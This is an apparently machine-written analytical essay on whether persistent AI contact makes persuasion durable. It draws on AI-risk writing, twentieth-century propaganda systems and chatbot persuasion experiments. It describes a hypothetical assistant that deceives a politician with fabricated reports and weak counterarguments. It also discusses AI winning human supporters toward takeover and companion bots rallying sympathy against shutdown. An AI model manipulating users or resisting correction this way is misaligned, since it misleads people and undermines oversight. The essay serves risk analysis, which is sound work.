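# Whether constant, personal contact with an AI makes its persuasion harder to undo

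## What would it take to undo persuasion by an AI that never leaves?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do. It mostly involves chatbots built on large language models, which write replies to whatever a user types, and the algorithms that choose what people see online. Researchers have spent several years measuring how far one conversation with a chatbot moves a person's opinion. Fewer have studied what happens afterward, when the AI that changed someone's mind is still available, has a record of the conversation and can resume it. This later stage matters to people who study misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, because such a system could benefit from lasting human support. A government or company that controls an obedient AI could benefit from it too.

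An essay from early 2026, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes a hypothetical case in which a busy politician relies on an AI assistant every day. The politician once dismissed the assistant's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The assistant spent hours helping to salvage the situation, and after that the politician took its warnings seriously. Now it falsely warns that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician. Over the following month, other signs turn up. The chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think-tank report criticizes years of the adviser's foreign-policy suggestions, and constituents write in about the very issue the adviser said to ignore. AI fabricated the report and wrote some of the letters. When the politician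 has a doubt and asks the same assistant for evidence against the claim, it offers the worst counterarguments available.

The politician takes doubts about what the AI said straight back to the AI. Someone who doubted a speech on the radio could only tell a spouse or a colleague, or keep the doubt private, and the speaker never heard about it.

People may also express their doubts less forcefully to an AI than to a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with a language model instructed to argue for the opposite of their starting view. Some believed their partner was another participant, and others believed it was a chatbot. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. When researchers asked why, many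 people described an AI as having no real opinion, or one so fixed that arguing with it was pointless. Exercise times are very different from political loyalty, and these partners were strangers, not assistants with a year's record of good advice. Still, a doubter who sees no point in arguing will tend to ask a question instead, which leaves the AI to choose the answer.

### How persuasion comes undone

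Writers use "persuasion" in a narrow and a broad sense. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, limits it to changing minds by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation, which works by deceiving them, as separate. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, counts any directed attempt to shift beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity, including by deception or by building relationships. The broad sense suits the politician's case better, because the assistant lied about the adviser, and the lie worked because the assistant had earned trust with good advice. Loyalty goes further than belief in any single claim, since it is a lasting readiness to take someone's side, including on questions that have not come up yet.

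Reinforcement here means repeated contact that renews an earlier persuasion. It is unrelated to reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward. A morning news summary that dwells on the adviser's latest misstep would reinforce the politician's suspicion, and so would a sympathetic chat about it in the evening.

Reversibility is how fully and how quickly a persuaded person or population can return to the views they would otherwise hold, and what they must give up to do so. Because opinions also change for other reasons, a persuaded person should be compared with a similar person who never had the contact, which is why experimenters use control groups. We shouldn't expect someone persuaded at twenty and free of the persuader at thirty to return to the opinions of a twenty-year-old. A recovery can also go well in one respect and badly in another. A population might recover completely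 but take a generation, or recover within weeks but have to give up a tool that its hospitals and tax offices depend on.

Most persuasion fades on its own, as people forget the argument, hear others and drift back towards the views that their surroundings support. This decay can be quick. The commentary *AI Companion Piece* reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of AI conversations remained after a month. Correction can work faster. Someone supplies a fact or an argument that undoes the earlier one, as when the adviser produces a diary showing where he was that week. Contact with the persuader can also end, because the person closes the account or because the provider or a government shuts the service down. Ending contact allows forgetting and outside arguments to weaken the persuasion again, though it changes nobody's mind by itself.

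### The worry, in four premises

The case for expecting AI to do worse damage than the propagandists of the past runs like this:

1. Personal interaction time has limited human persuaders. Long one-to-one contact changes people more than broadcasts do, and no movement has ever had enough persuaders to give that contact to everyone.
2. AI removes the limit. A single system can hold separate conversations with millions of people at any hour, and fit each one to the listener.
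3. People will give AI that time, because it is useful or because they enjoy its company.
4. Steady contact blocks every way of undoing persuasion. The AI renews the effect before it fades and answers corrections (or filters them out), and leaving becomes more painful the more a person relies on it.

If all four hold, loyalty won by such an AI would be harder to undo than loyalty won by posters, speeches and broadcasts.

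The fullest early statement of the argument is *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes. The essay draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, who also works on the risks of advanced AI, but does not necessarily represent his views. Barnes found the evidence for existing persuasion techniques mixed and thought that people had probably exaggerated the effects of social media. The essay also argues that evolution should have made humans hard for an untrusted party to manipulate in a short encounter, since that weakness would have harmed their ancestors. Barnes judged that friends and partners probably have a much larger influence on a person's views, but admitted that good data are hard to get. On this account, persuaders are limited by how little time they spend with each person, and an AI that spends many hours with someone could have a very large effect with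 no more than human skill.

Barnes set separate thresholds for persuasion by a companion and by an assistant. In the companion test, someone gets an AI persona made for them and talks to it as much as they like. Persuasion is "moderately competent" if, after some months, there is about an even chance that the person has formed an emotional bond with the persona, wants to continue, and has shifted in opinion about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would shift them. Whoever runs the persona controls what the opinions are. In the assistant test, the assistant earns trust by giving correct and relevant answers on everyday matters where the person knows the truth. The threshold is about an even chance that, because of this record, the person comes to rely on the assistant above human friends where they do not know the truth, lets it filter most of the information they receive,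 and ends up locked in to the product. The politician's infrastructure bill built trust in the same way, because a warning that came true made a later warning believable even though the politician had no easy way to check it.

The essay also sets a higher threshold, for "highly competent" persuasion. An AI meets it if people who know that it may be lying to them still have an even chance, after talking to it, of trusting it more than their other sources. But Barnes required this trust to last only a few days, and allowed that another persuasive system might break it sooner. The companion and the assistant are a greater concern for reversibility, though they are less impressive persuaders, because they work slowly and produce an attachment or a habit.

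Barnes estimated that the threat from AI persuasion is perhaps a tenth the size of the threat from more standard alignment failures, in which an AI seeks power by other means as well. Barnes found this division confusing, though, and also estimated that about a quarter of alignment-failure catastrophes might include society-wide persuasion. The essay limits the danger to worlds in which AI develops fairly slowly, because companions and assistants need several years to spread before they can shape people's politics.

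Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, had made a related case about ideologies rather than individuals a year earlier, in the essay *Persuasion Tools*. Kokotajlo listed tools that already existed in weak form, including feeds that decide what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next, and expected ideological movements to use them both to win converts and to fortify existing believers against rival ideas. Ideologies would then spread better and be harder to eradicate from the people who hold them. Kokotajlo expected gradual change and improving defences rather than a sudden collapse of public reason, and gave only a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment. One argument in the essay bears directly on constant contact. Past propagandists learned slowly what worked, from noisy and delayed signals,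 whereas a system that talks with a whole population learns constantly and can use the reply that best settles a doubt in one city in every other city the same day.

The blogger Dynomight became more concerned about AI persuasion, citing time and trust. According to the summary in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Dynomight listed five points missed earlier: people are very persuadable, the AI would be everywhere, it could be totally honest and candid, opting out would be painful, and everyone else would be using it. The point about honesty is the least obvious and perhaps the most troubling, because correction usually works by exposing a falsehood, and an AI that persuades by choosing which true things to mention, over thousands of conversations, leaves none to expose. Opting out could be painful even for someone with no affection for the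 AI. For example, a legislator who gives up a brilliant AI adviser while every rival keeps theirs will lose arguments.

Of the four premises, the least settled by current evidence is that people will give AI their time. There is now little doubt that AI can argue well. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with champion debaters and professional political canvassers in nearly 20,000 text conversations about policy, and found that the models moved people's views about 5 points further than the humans did. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for such persuasion outside the laboratory, where any campaign or intelligence agency could now buy it, and found no evidence of it. Tadepalli writes that AIs can win the debate, but "they can't make you listen". Campaigns have to get the attention of people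 who would rather be doing something else, while experimenters recruit participants to sit through a conversation.

That is a strong objection to the idea of a chatbot that seeks out converts. It is weaker against an assistant, because people who open one to draft a letter or check a symptom are already paying attention to it when politics comes up. Companions fall somewhere between. Barnes sketched a pessimistic future in which 30% of young single people talk to one regularly, and another in which companions are legal but embarrassing and perhaps 5% of people use them. The danger is much greater in the first, and the technology alone won't determine which happens.

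A commenter on Barnes's essay doubted that personal contact was needed. The commenter argued that if AI made censorship a hundred times cheaper and ordinary propaganda twice as effective, whichever ideologies had the tools would gain ground and become entrenched, even without AI companions. This may well be right, but it describes a stronger version of an old danger, and the old remedies would apply to it. The more specific claim about contact is that an AI that knows each supporter and never goes away changes what those remedies can do.

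### The case that upkeep is a weakness

The same facts support the opposite conclusion. If an AI has to talk to its supporters every day to keep them, its influence depends on data centres, electricity, someone to pay for both, a model that keeps promoting the same views from one version to the next, and users who keep opening the app. If any of these is interrupted, the influence may start to fade. People who have made a creed their own need none of this to teach it to their children and hold their neighbours to it long after the preacher has died.

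An example with invented numbers shows how much a persuasive effect can depend on continued contact. Suppose that one conversation a month moves a person 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that 40% of the effect survives to the following month. The total effect is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it never passes 16.7, which is 10 divided by 0.6. If the conversations stop once the effect is near that limit, it drops to 6.7 points in a month, 2.7 in two months and about 1 in three. Ten years of contact would leave almost the same effect as three months. On these assumptions, repeated conversations maintain the change in opinion but don't make it fade more slowly once they stop.

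So for the worry to hold, long contact would have to do more than repeat the persuasion. It would have to raise the survival rate itself, say from 40% to 80% or 90%. This could happen if a person built an identity around the view, lost the friends who would have argued against it, or defended it in public so often that backing down became humiliating. Daily conversation doesn't necessarily lead to any of these, and whether they occur is an empirical question.

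Central control may also make an AI's persuasion easier to undo. A government that wanted to undo the work of ten thousand human agitators would have to find and persuade or silence each of them, but a company that discovers its model telling a lie can try to retrain the model. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* allows that alerting the company may be easier than convincing the officials who have come to believe the lie. In the essay's story, half a dozen sources seem to confirm the charge against the adviser, which makes the politician's belief look very well supported. But all of them lead back in some way to the same AI, so the belief could lose all that support at once if the AI stopped running.

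In the comments on that essay, one reader observed that human technical advisers are often biased too, and exaggerate the threats in their own field, without having been deadly to democracy. The author replied that politicians had still done the important thinking themselves and could talk to people who disagreed, whereas a strong AI would sit between them and most of what they read. The reader granted the danger for very capable AI but wanted to call it a temptation to defer, which has little to do with skill at persuading. Someone who has merely deferred should be easier to win back than someone who was persuaded, because they have few reasons of their own to keep the view once the adviser is gone.

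The upkeep argument doesn't settle the matter, for two reasons. First, people act on their beliefs, and the effects of those actions can outlast the beliefs. The politician's suspicion may fade within months of the assistant's removal, but by then the adviser has been gone for a year and has a new job. Second, somebody has to remove the assistant. Barnes imagined companies under threat of regulation using their companion bots to win sympathy for an AI that is "afraid of getting modified or shut down". If the AI's supporters include voters, ministers or the company's own staff, they can resist its removal and so protect the contact that keeps them persuaded.

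### Why supporters matter to a takeover

Much of the literature on AI takeover concerns systems that act for themselves, by breaking into computers or running laboratories. Tadepalli notes that before an AI can act in the world on its own, it could instead convince people to act on its behalf. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) considers superhuman manipulation a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover. Linch adds that even without a takeover, persuasion could entrench preferences that people would have dropped after better reflection.

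*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes how an AI that wanted power could pick a human proxy, or more realistically several, and help them take over a nation. The essay says faster paths probably exist, but individual humans have seized countries before, so this one is possible. The author's friend disagreed, arguing that power is something like an efficient market, where others have already taken the easy gains, and that societies notice strange events and push back. In this view, a country has time to react, whereas a computer can be compromised from one minute to the next.

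How much it matters whether persuasion can be undone depends on how long the AI needs its supporters. If it needs them for an afternoon, to approve a deployment or hesitate over a shutdown order, persuasion that fades in a week is enough, and no later change of heart will help. If its plan runs through elections, appointments and budgets, people have to stay loyal for years, despite criticism and their other attachments. Constant contact would help an AI most with a long plan like this, and interrupting that contact would set it back most.

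The worry and the upkeep argument therefore disagree less than they seem to about what happens while the AI is present. They part over whether anyone can remove it and what remains afterwards. Three questions need separate answers, because good news on one can sit beside bad news on another:

1. While contact lasts, can anything undo the persuasion?
2. Can the user, the provider or a government end the contact?
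3. Once the contact has ended, does the effect fade?

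## How did human movements keep people persuaded, and what happened when they stopped?

The big one-party states of the twentieth century used posters and speeches, but they also sent people to talk with their neighbours and workmates in factories, on doorsteps and in evening meetings, and kept this up for years. These systems are the nearest precedent for an AI that stays in touch with everyone it persuades. Comparing such an AI only with posters and speeches would make it look newer than it is.

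### Agitators, wardens and study groups

*Modernization of Party Propaganda in the USSR* explains that a Soviet "propagandist" was a Communist Party member who instructed other members. Agitators explained the party's version of the news to the general population, mostly to their own workmates. In *Public Opinion in Soviet Russia* (1950), the sociologist Alex Inkeles treated this face-to-face work as a system in its own right, starting with *Communist Propaganda* and continuing in the chapters that follow it. There were around two million agitators at the time, or roughly one for every ninety people. Party officials were often unhappy with them. At one four-day meeting they complained that agitation was amateurish and neglected, and that many of the people responsible for it were apathetic. It is harder to say whether agitation worked. Inkeles cautions in the *Author's Preface* that the book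 does not describe what Soviet people thought of the regime, because only direct contact with them could show that.

In Nazi Germany the party's lowest official was the block warden, who was responsible for some 40 to 60 households. There were several hundred thousand wardens by the start of the war. They collected donations, delivered party literature and pressed people to attend meetings. They also kept notes on each household, including who gave little and who failed to hang out a flag, and residents knew that the visits were also inspections.

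China went furthest, with study groups of ten to twelve people in every village, school, factory, farm and jail, as the psychologist Edgar Schein describes in *Brainwashing* (1960). A party activist usually led the group and reported on its members' progress. Members read a text or heard a lecture, then worked out what it meant for their own lives. The organisers allowed and expected them to voice doubts about the official view, but whenever someone did, all the others had to argue for that view, and the discussion was supposed to end in unanimous agreement. Each member also wrote an autobiography, or dictated one to a scribe, and the group searched it for the origins of incorrect ideas.

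Movements relied on people to answer doubts as they arose. In a study group, a member's doubts tended to come out, and then ten people replied to them.

The Chinese Communists claimed that in special campaigns they could mobilise 15% of the population to persuade the other 85%, or one persuader for fewer than six people. Even if that claim was several times too high, it weakens the premise that no movement has had enough persuaders to give everyone personal attention. Skilled persuaders were scarcer. Schein thought the results depended heavily on the skill of the activists in charge, and nearly all the Western prisoners who seemed to have changed their beliefs came from one Beijing prison, where the staff were unusually able and motivated.

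### Obedience that looked like belief

All three states also punished dissent, so it is hard to tell what the talking achieved. In China each citizen was responsible for several others and had to report any deviation in thought or action. Meetings at which villagers accused a landlord could lead straight to a trial and perhaps an execution. People under that kind of pressure say what is expected of them, and almost every visitor to China in the 1950s remarked on how alike everyone sounded.

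The agreement did not seem to go deep. When Mao Zedong invited criticism under the slogan "let a hundred flowers bloom", a burst of it followed. People who fled the country said that members of study groups often took part without conviction, and Westerners released from Chinese prisons reported meeting many political prisoners who had not changed their minds at all. Schein concluded that the effects were uneven, but he had little doubt that the idealism of the message had moved many serious young people.

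Someone who only complied with a movement can reverse as soon as the threat ends, because they never believed in it. When a dictatorship falls and its supporters seem to vanish within weeks, much of their support had been only compliance. Those collapses are therefore weak evidence of how quickly belief fades. They may even make AI persuasion look easier to undo than it is, because a chatbot has no police to enforce loyalty, at least in a free country, so any loyalty it wins is more likely to be real.

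Germany after 1945 shows that some belief can outlast the system that promoted it. The Nazi party, its wardens and its broadcasts were gone, and praising them brought no reward. Yet in surveys by the American occupation authorities, about half of the Germans questioned still called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out.

The Korean War came close to providing a proper test of whether people believed a regime or only complied with it. In such a test, people who had never supported the regime would spend a couple of years in daily contact with its persuaders, and then be sent somewhere they could safely say what they thought.

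### The prison camps in Korea

North Korean and Chinese forces captured 7,190 Americans during the Korean War, of whom 4,428 survived, according to the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War's *POW The Fight Continues After the Battle* (1955). Most were captured in the winter of 1950–51 and came home in 1953. In captivity, some made broadcasts praising the Chinese Communists, signed peace petitions and confessed to dropping biological weapons. Many Americans concluded, according to Bryn Mawr College, that the Communists could "brainwash" anyone in their control.

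The Chinese began by telling prisoners who expected torture, "Congratulations, you have been liberated". They said the men were misguided workers whom capitalists had tricked into fighting, and that anyone willing to study the truth would be treated leniently. But conditions were terrible, and Schein estimates that more than 40% of the prisoners died in the first six months, from hunger, cold, wounds and disease. The Chinese blamed this on American bombing of the supply lines, expressed sympathy, and gave more food and medicine to men who cooperated.

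In the permanent camps, from the spring of 1951, food and shelter improved, and the Chinese began breaking up the prisoners' ties to one another. They moved the officers, and later the sergeants, elsewhere and put the lowest-ranking or most cooperative men in charge of squads. They banned religious services and any recreation they had not organised themselves, and they removed any natural leader who emerged. Informers were everywhere, and the Chinese let prisoners know that their private conversations had been reported, so no one could be sure that his best friend was not an informer. They delivered mail only if it was harmless or contained bad news. They told men who asked about missing letters that none had arrived, which suggested that their families had given up on them.

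The isolated prisoners had to attend a daily lecture, followed by a group discussion monitored by an official or a cooperative prisoner. They also wrote autobiographies, and interrogators traced each misfortune in them to the American political system. The camp newspaper ran essay contests with food as the prize, and the most pro-Communist essay always won. Prisoners whom the Chinese regarded as "progressives" wore a peace dove on the lapel and could move about more freely. The Chinese sent persistent resisters to separate compounds for hard labour.

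Much of the cooperation grew out of small steps. Global Dashboard's *Coercive persuasion* (2007), drawing on Schein's work, describes how a prisoner would first admit something minor, such as that America had faults. He would then write out and sign a list of those faults, and later read it to a discussion group or over the radio. The camps got many men to commit themselves publicly this way, which should have made it harder for them to back down.

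The programme produced a lot of useful propaganda but converted hardly any prisoners to Communism. Estimates of how many Americans collaborated range from 10% to 70%, depending on which acts are counted, from signing a peace petition to informing on a friend. The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War found that at most 192 men, or 1 in 23 survivors, could be charged with serious offences against their comrades or their country. Twenty-one Americans, fewer than 1 in 200 survivors, refused to go home, and most of them later left China. Schein writes that there was virtually no ideological conversion and calls the programme a dramatic failure in that respect. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) concludes that "the indoctrination was not very effective but the social control" was.

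Other observers made a similar distinction. Albert Biderman, a psychologist who charted the interrogators' methods in 1956, argued that prisoners told them whatever would make the torture stop (Bryn Mawr College, *Albert Biderman*). A CIA review of two books on thought reform noted that prisoners in that setting found it very hard not to produce a confession, or even some evidence of conversion if the situation called for it.

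The damage that did last a while was emotional. Schein and others found the returning men emotionally flat and unwilling to get involved with anyone, and some needed weeks or months to feel comfortable in close relationships again. After two years among informers, they had learned to trust nobody, including their captors. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton interviewed and observed repatriated men, and ran group therapy for them, during the 16 to 19 days between their release and their arrival in San Francisco. His *Home by Ship* (1954) describes how their reactions shifted over the voyage and possible problems of adjustment ahead.

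The camps show that constant contact is not enough, but they were a poor version of what an AI could offer. The lecturers often made laughable claims; one told a room of American soldiers that very few Americans owned a car. They also belonged to an enemy army, and many in their audience had watched friends die. Above all, a prisoner who signed a petition to get extra food knew why he had signed it, and could blame hunger once he was free. Someone who tells a chatbot every evening, without being threatened, that a certain party is right has no such excuse, so the same small steps might commit that person more strongly.

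### The few who changed

After the revolution, China arrested several hundred Western missionaries, students, doctors and businessmen. From 1953 onwards, some of them reached Hong Kong and insisted that they really had been spies, that they had deserved prison and that they had been treated very leniently. There was no evidence that they had spied, and other former prisoners described the same prisons as brutal. They were out of their captors' reach by then, so compliance doesn't easily explain what they said.

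Chinese prisons relied on cellmates to reform Western prisoners. A Westerner was put in a cell with several Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform and believed it was their duty to help him see his guilt. The whole cell's progress depended on his. They shouted at him, humiliated him and sometimes beat him, around the clock, for weeks or months. If he was in manacles, he needed them to feed him. He was supposed to see that things he had actually done were crimes, so an invented confession was not enough. For example, a letter home about a trip through farmland could count as giving economic information to the enemy.

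When several people were watching, at least one of them was likely to see through any evasion. Schein also thought it almost impossible to resist three or more people who seem to have reached the same view independently. The AI in the politician's case faked this kind of agreement.

The turning point often came when the prisoner realised that his cellmates were sincerely trying to reform themselves too, and he began to feel guilty for hating them. One man in the study, falsely accused of espionage, had held out for two years. Then he remembered leaving a friend's house in China one morning, finding a man dead of hunger on the doorstep, and feeling mostly annoyed that his day was spoiled. He came to see this as proof that he had been selfish all his life, and from there he accepted that he was guilty. The guilt he felt was tied to this true memory, not to the espionage.

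This part would be difficult for an AI to copy. People may doubt that a chatbot is sincere, and it has no life of its own to reform. It also can't physically confine its user. But it may have a good deal of information about what its user feels guilty about.

Schein estimates that perhaps only 50 Americans and Europeans went through the full process, and says that lasting, professed conversion was rare even among Westerners in Chinese prisons. Schein and colleagues later interviewed fifteen people, three to five years after the experience. They chose people who had felt the full force of the prison, whether or not it had worked, so the results can't show how often it did. Several of those who had shown Communist influence on release had reconsidered at home and now wondered how they could have believed what they had said. Several swung back and forth between sympathy for China and for the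 West. Several others still believed they had been guilty, and meant to live by what they had learned even if their neighbours were hostile. Lifton, who interviewed expelled Westerners in Hong Kong, also found very few lasting converts.

In Schein's account, whether the new attitudes lasted depended on whether they fitted the person's other values and whether people at home supported them. The lasting converts had built on ethical ideas that Communism shares with other creeds, such as unselfishness, and these needed no support from Beijing. This bears on the argument that influence requiring daily upkeep is weak, because persuasion can last without upkeep once it is tied to something the person already cares about. Here, though, that took extreme pressure and succeeded with only a handful of people.

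The released prisoners, soldiers and civilians alike, returned to a country where nearly everyone rejected what their captors had taught. Family, newspapers and employers all pulled them back towards their old views. Someone who gives up a persuasive AI while friends, colleagues and favourite writers go on using it would get much less of this help. The prisoners' quick recovery is therefore a better guide to what would happen if a country shut off a foreign AI that few of its people used than to what would happen if one person quit in a population devoted to it.

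### A radio network changes sides

The prisoners escaped their persuaders. German radio listeners in 1933 had the opposite experience: the contact continued, but its message changed.

Under the Weimar Republic, political news on German radio had an anti-Nazi slant. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues measured its effect on votes by using differences in radio reception between towns. Reception depended partly on where the transmitters stood and what lay in between, which had little to do with a town's politics. If two towns are alike in size, religion and past voting, but hills block the signal to one of them and their votes then diverge, radio is a likely cause.

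Between 1930 and early 1933, the Nazis won a smaller share of the vote where people could receive radio. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the Nazis took over the broadcasts. When Germany voted again on 5 March, the earlier effect had been "fully undone in just one month". The study also found that Nazi radio propaganda worked best where antisemitism already had a long history, so its effect depended on the audience as well as on who controlled the broadcasts.

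The March election took place amid arrests and street violence, and fear must have changed some votes. But stormtroopers operated in towns with and without good radio reception, so fear could explain the result only if people were more afraid where the signal was stronger.

Election returns show only vote totals, so they can't show how individual listeners' views changed, whereas modern experiments on partisan television follow individual viewers. Perhaps listeners forgot years of anti-Nazi news in five weeks. More plausibly, some of its influence remained and the new broadcasts had an equally strong opposite effect. Either way, long exposure did not give listeners lasting protection when the same source changed its message.

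A company that had retrained a lying AI assistant could use the same daily contact, with the same trusting users, to undo the harm. This might work much faster than switching the assistant off and waiting. But someone who took control of a trustworthy assistant could use that contact to cause harm, as happened with German radio. Broadcasts that had restrained the Nazis began to help them as soon as the government changed, and reached listeners through the radios they already owned.

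### What changes when the agents are machines

The most obvious difference between human agents and an AI is how much time and money personal contact takes. A two-hour meeting of an eleven-person study group took 22 hours of human time, and each member could be the centre of attention for about 11 minutes. An AI could talk to each of the eleven alone for the full two hours, and the computing for an hour of text chat probably costs less than a dollar. A block warden who spent 20 minutes with each of 50 households needed nearly 17 hours to visit them all once. Most wardens and agitators also had jobs, so it's unsurprising that so many did the minimum.

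Human movements kept records too, in autobiographies, household files and reports from cell leaders. But somebody had to read them, and an agitator who moved away took most of what he knew with him. An AI can retrieve the relevant part of a year's conversations whenever the user returns.

Human movements constantly struggled to keep their message consistent. During the civil war in China, the Communist Party scattered its activists across the countryside and let them adapt the message to local conditions. By the 1940s the leadership had found that the activists' beliefs were drifting from the party line, so it launched a campaign of self-criticism and group study and expelled those who refused. The party had to keep persuading its own activists, and it later used much the same methods on the population.

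The most careful discussion of whether machines would have this problem is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Barnes's essay also draws on their ideas. The paper examines whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would let an institution pursue fixed goals for millions of years. Today an institution has to delegate to humans, who also want safety, status and sex. Their goals shift with hunger, age, disapproval from the people around them and good arguments. Regimes lose their agents this way, and many coups succeed because soldiers or police who could have stopped them stand aside.

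An institution staffed by AI could avoid much of this. It could store its goals as data in many places and check the copies against each other. If each copy suffers random damage independently, the chance that most of them are wrong falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Perfect storage doesn't solve everything, because an AI working in the world has to learn, and learning might alter what it wants. The essay proposes several remedies:

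- For a hard decision, start up a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needs to know.
- Start several copies, give them the arguments in different orders, and see whether they agree.
- Return systems that do routine work to a tested state as often as possible.
- Where a system has to build up long experience, have less experienced systems supervise it and test it again and again.

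The authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely to happen, and they assume someone has already worked out how to give an AI the intended goals. They also admit they can't rule out every source of drift.

These remedies would be harder to apply to an AI persuader. It is useful because it remembers each person, but the essay treats such long experience as risky, and the persuader would constantly hear objections that could change its views. Resetting it after every conversation would keep its views fixed but erase its memory of the people it talks to. Supervision by less experienced copies looks like the practical compromise, though it would require more computing.

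Even loyal agents can lose their audience. Soviet agitation suffered from bored agitators, but people can also tire of enthusiastic ones. Error correction can keep a persuader's message consistent, but it can't hide outside comparisons that undermine the message. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier.

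The greatest change may be that a government using obedient AI would no longer have to worry about its persuaders defecting. A human agitator could skip the talk and tell his workmates that the figures were nonsense, and a warden could leave a name out of his notes. Each act of this kind weakened the regime a little. If an AI is misaligned, its makers can test it, reset it and compare it with earlier versions, unless it has escaped their control. The tools that could keep a dictator's AI persuaders faithful for centuries can therefore also be used to catch and correct an AI that has begun to win followers for itself.

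## How fast does persuasion fade after a single conversation?

Continued contact helps an AI maintain its influence only if that influence would otherwise fade. The baseline is therefore a single persuasive exposure with no follow-up. Researchers survey people before the exposure, immediately afterwards and again weeks or months later, and compare them with a control group. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains in the later survey.

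### Campaign advertising

Political scientists were measuring how fast persuasion fades long before chatbots existed. In Texas in 2006, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomly chose when television advertisements for the incumbent governor, Rick Perry, would start in each media market and how many would run (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). They tracked voters' preferences by telephone poll. The main result, quoted in Washington Monthly (2012), was that every 1,000 gross rating points, roughly enough for the average person in the audience to see ten advertisements, raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 percentage points that week. A week later, the effect of the same advertisements was −0.17 points, or practically zero.

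Seth Hill and colleagues found that persuasion faded slightly more slowly in the 2000 presidential campaign. In an early version of their paper, 50% to 75% of the effect disappeared within a week and almost all of it within two, though a trace lasted at least six weeks.

An advertisement lasts half a minute and can't answer an objection. A conversation can, so its effects might be expected to last longer.

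### Conspiracy theories after two months

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found a persuasive effect that hardly faded. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a short statement, and the participant rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, about eight minutes in total, starting from the participant's own evidence. A control group talked with the AI about an unrelated topic, and everyone in both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

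In the first of two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points further in the treatment group than in the control group. The researchers asked again after ten days and after two months. At two months, the estimated change since the end of the conversation was 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

Those are the original figures, and the paper has since needed correcting. *Science* issued a warning about it because, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The accompanying summary still gives a fall in belief of about 20%, lasting two months. According to Retraction Watch's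 *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two new experiments.

### Politics after a month

Persuasion on political issues has faded faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the first of three experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points, or 41%, further than a 200-word message by the same model, which implies that the conversation had an immediate effect of about 10 points. A month later, 36% of the effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another, so people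 were still about 4 points from where they would otherwise have been.

Choices between candidates are harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned about 2,300 people to talk with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American presidential election. Afterwards, the two groups differed by about 3 points on a 100-point preference scale. The researchers contacted participants again more than a month later and compared each person's lasting change with their immediate change. On average, 34% of the immediate change remained.

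That method gives a more precise answer than comparing the two groups directly, but it assumes that nothing else caused both changes. The direct comparison gives a retention of 26% and is too imprecise to rule out zero. The data are noisy, as the answers about how people would vote if the election were held that day show. On voting for Harris, the gap between the groups was 3.06 points at first and 2.97 at the follow-up. On voting for Trump, it went from 2.22 points to 0.04. There is no obvious reason except chance why only the second gap nearly disappeared. A third is a fair summary of the study's retention figure, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

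### Experts and AI after ten months

The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and expert humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited several kinds of human persuader:

- 132 ordinary members of the public.
- 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with more than 1,100 entrants.
- 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.
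- 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

People did not know whether the persuader they were typing to was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and was about one of ten British policy proposals. AI moved people 8.2 points further than the ordinary members of the public did, 5.6 further than the tournament winners, 4.6 further than the debaters and 5.9 further than the canvassers.

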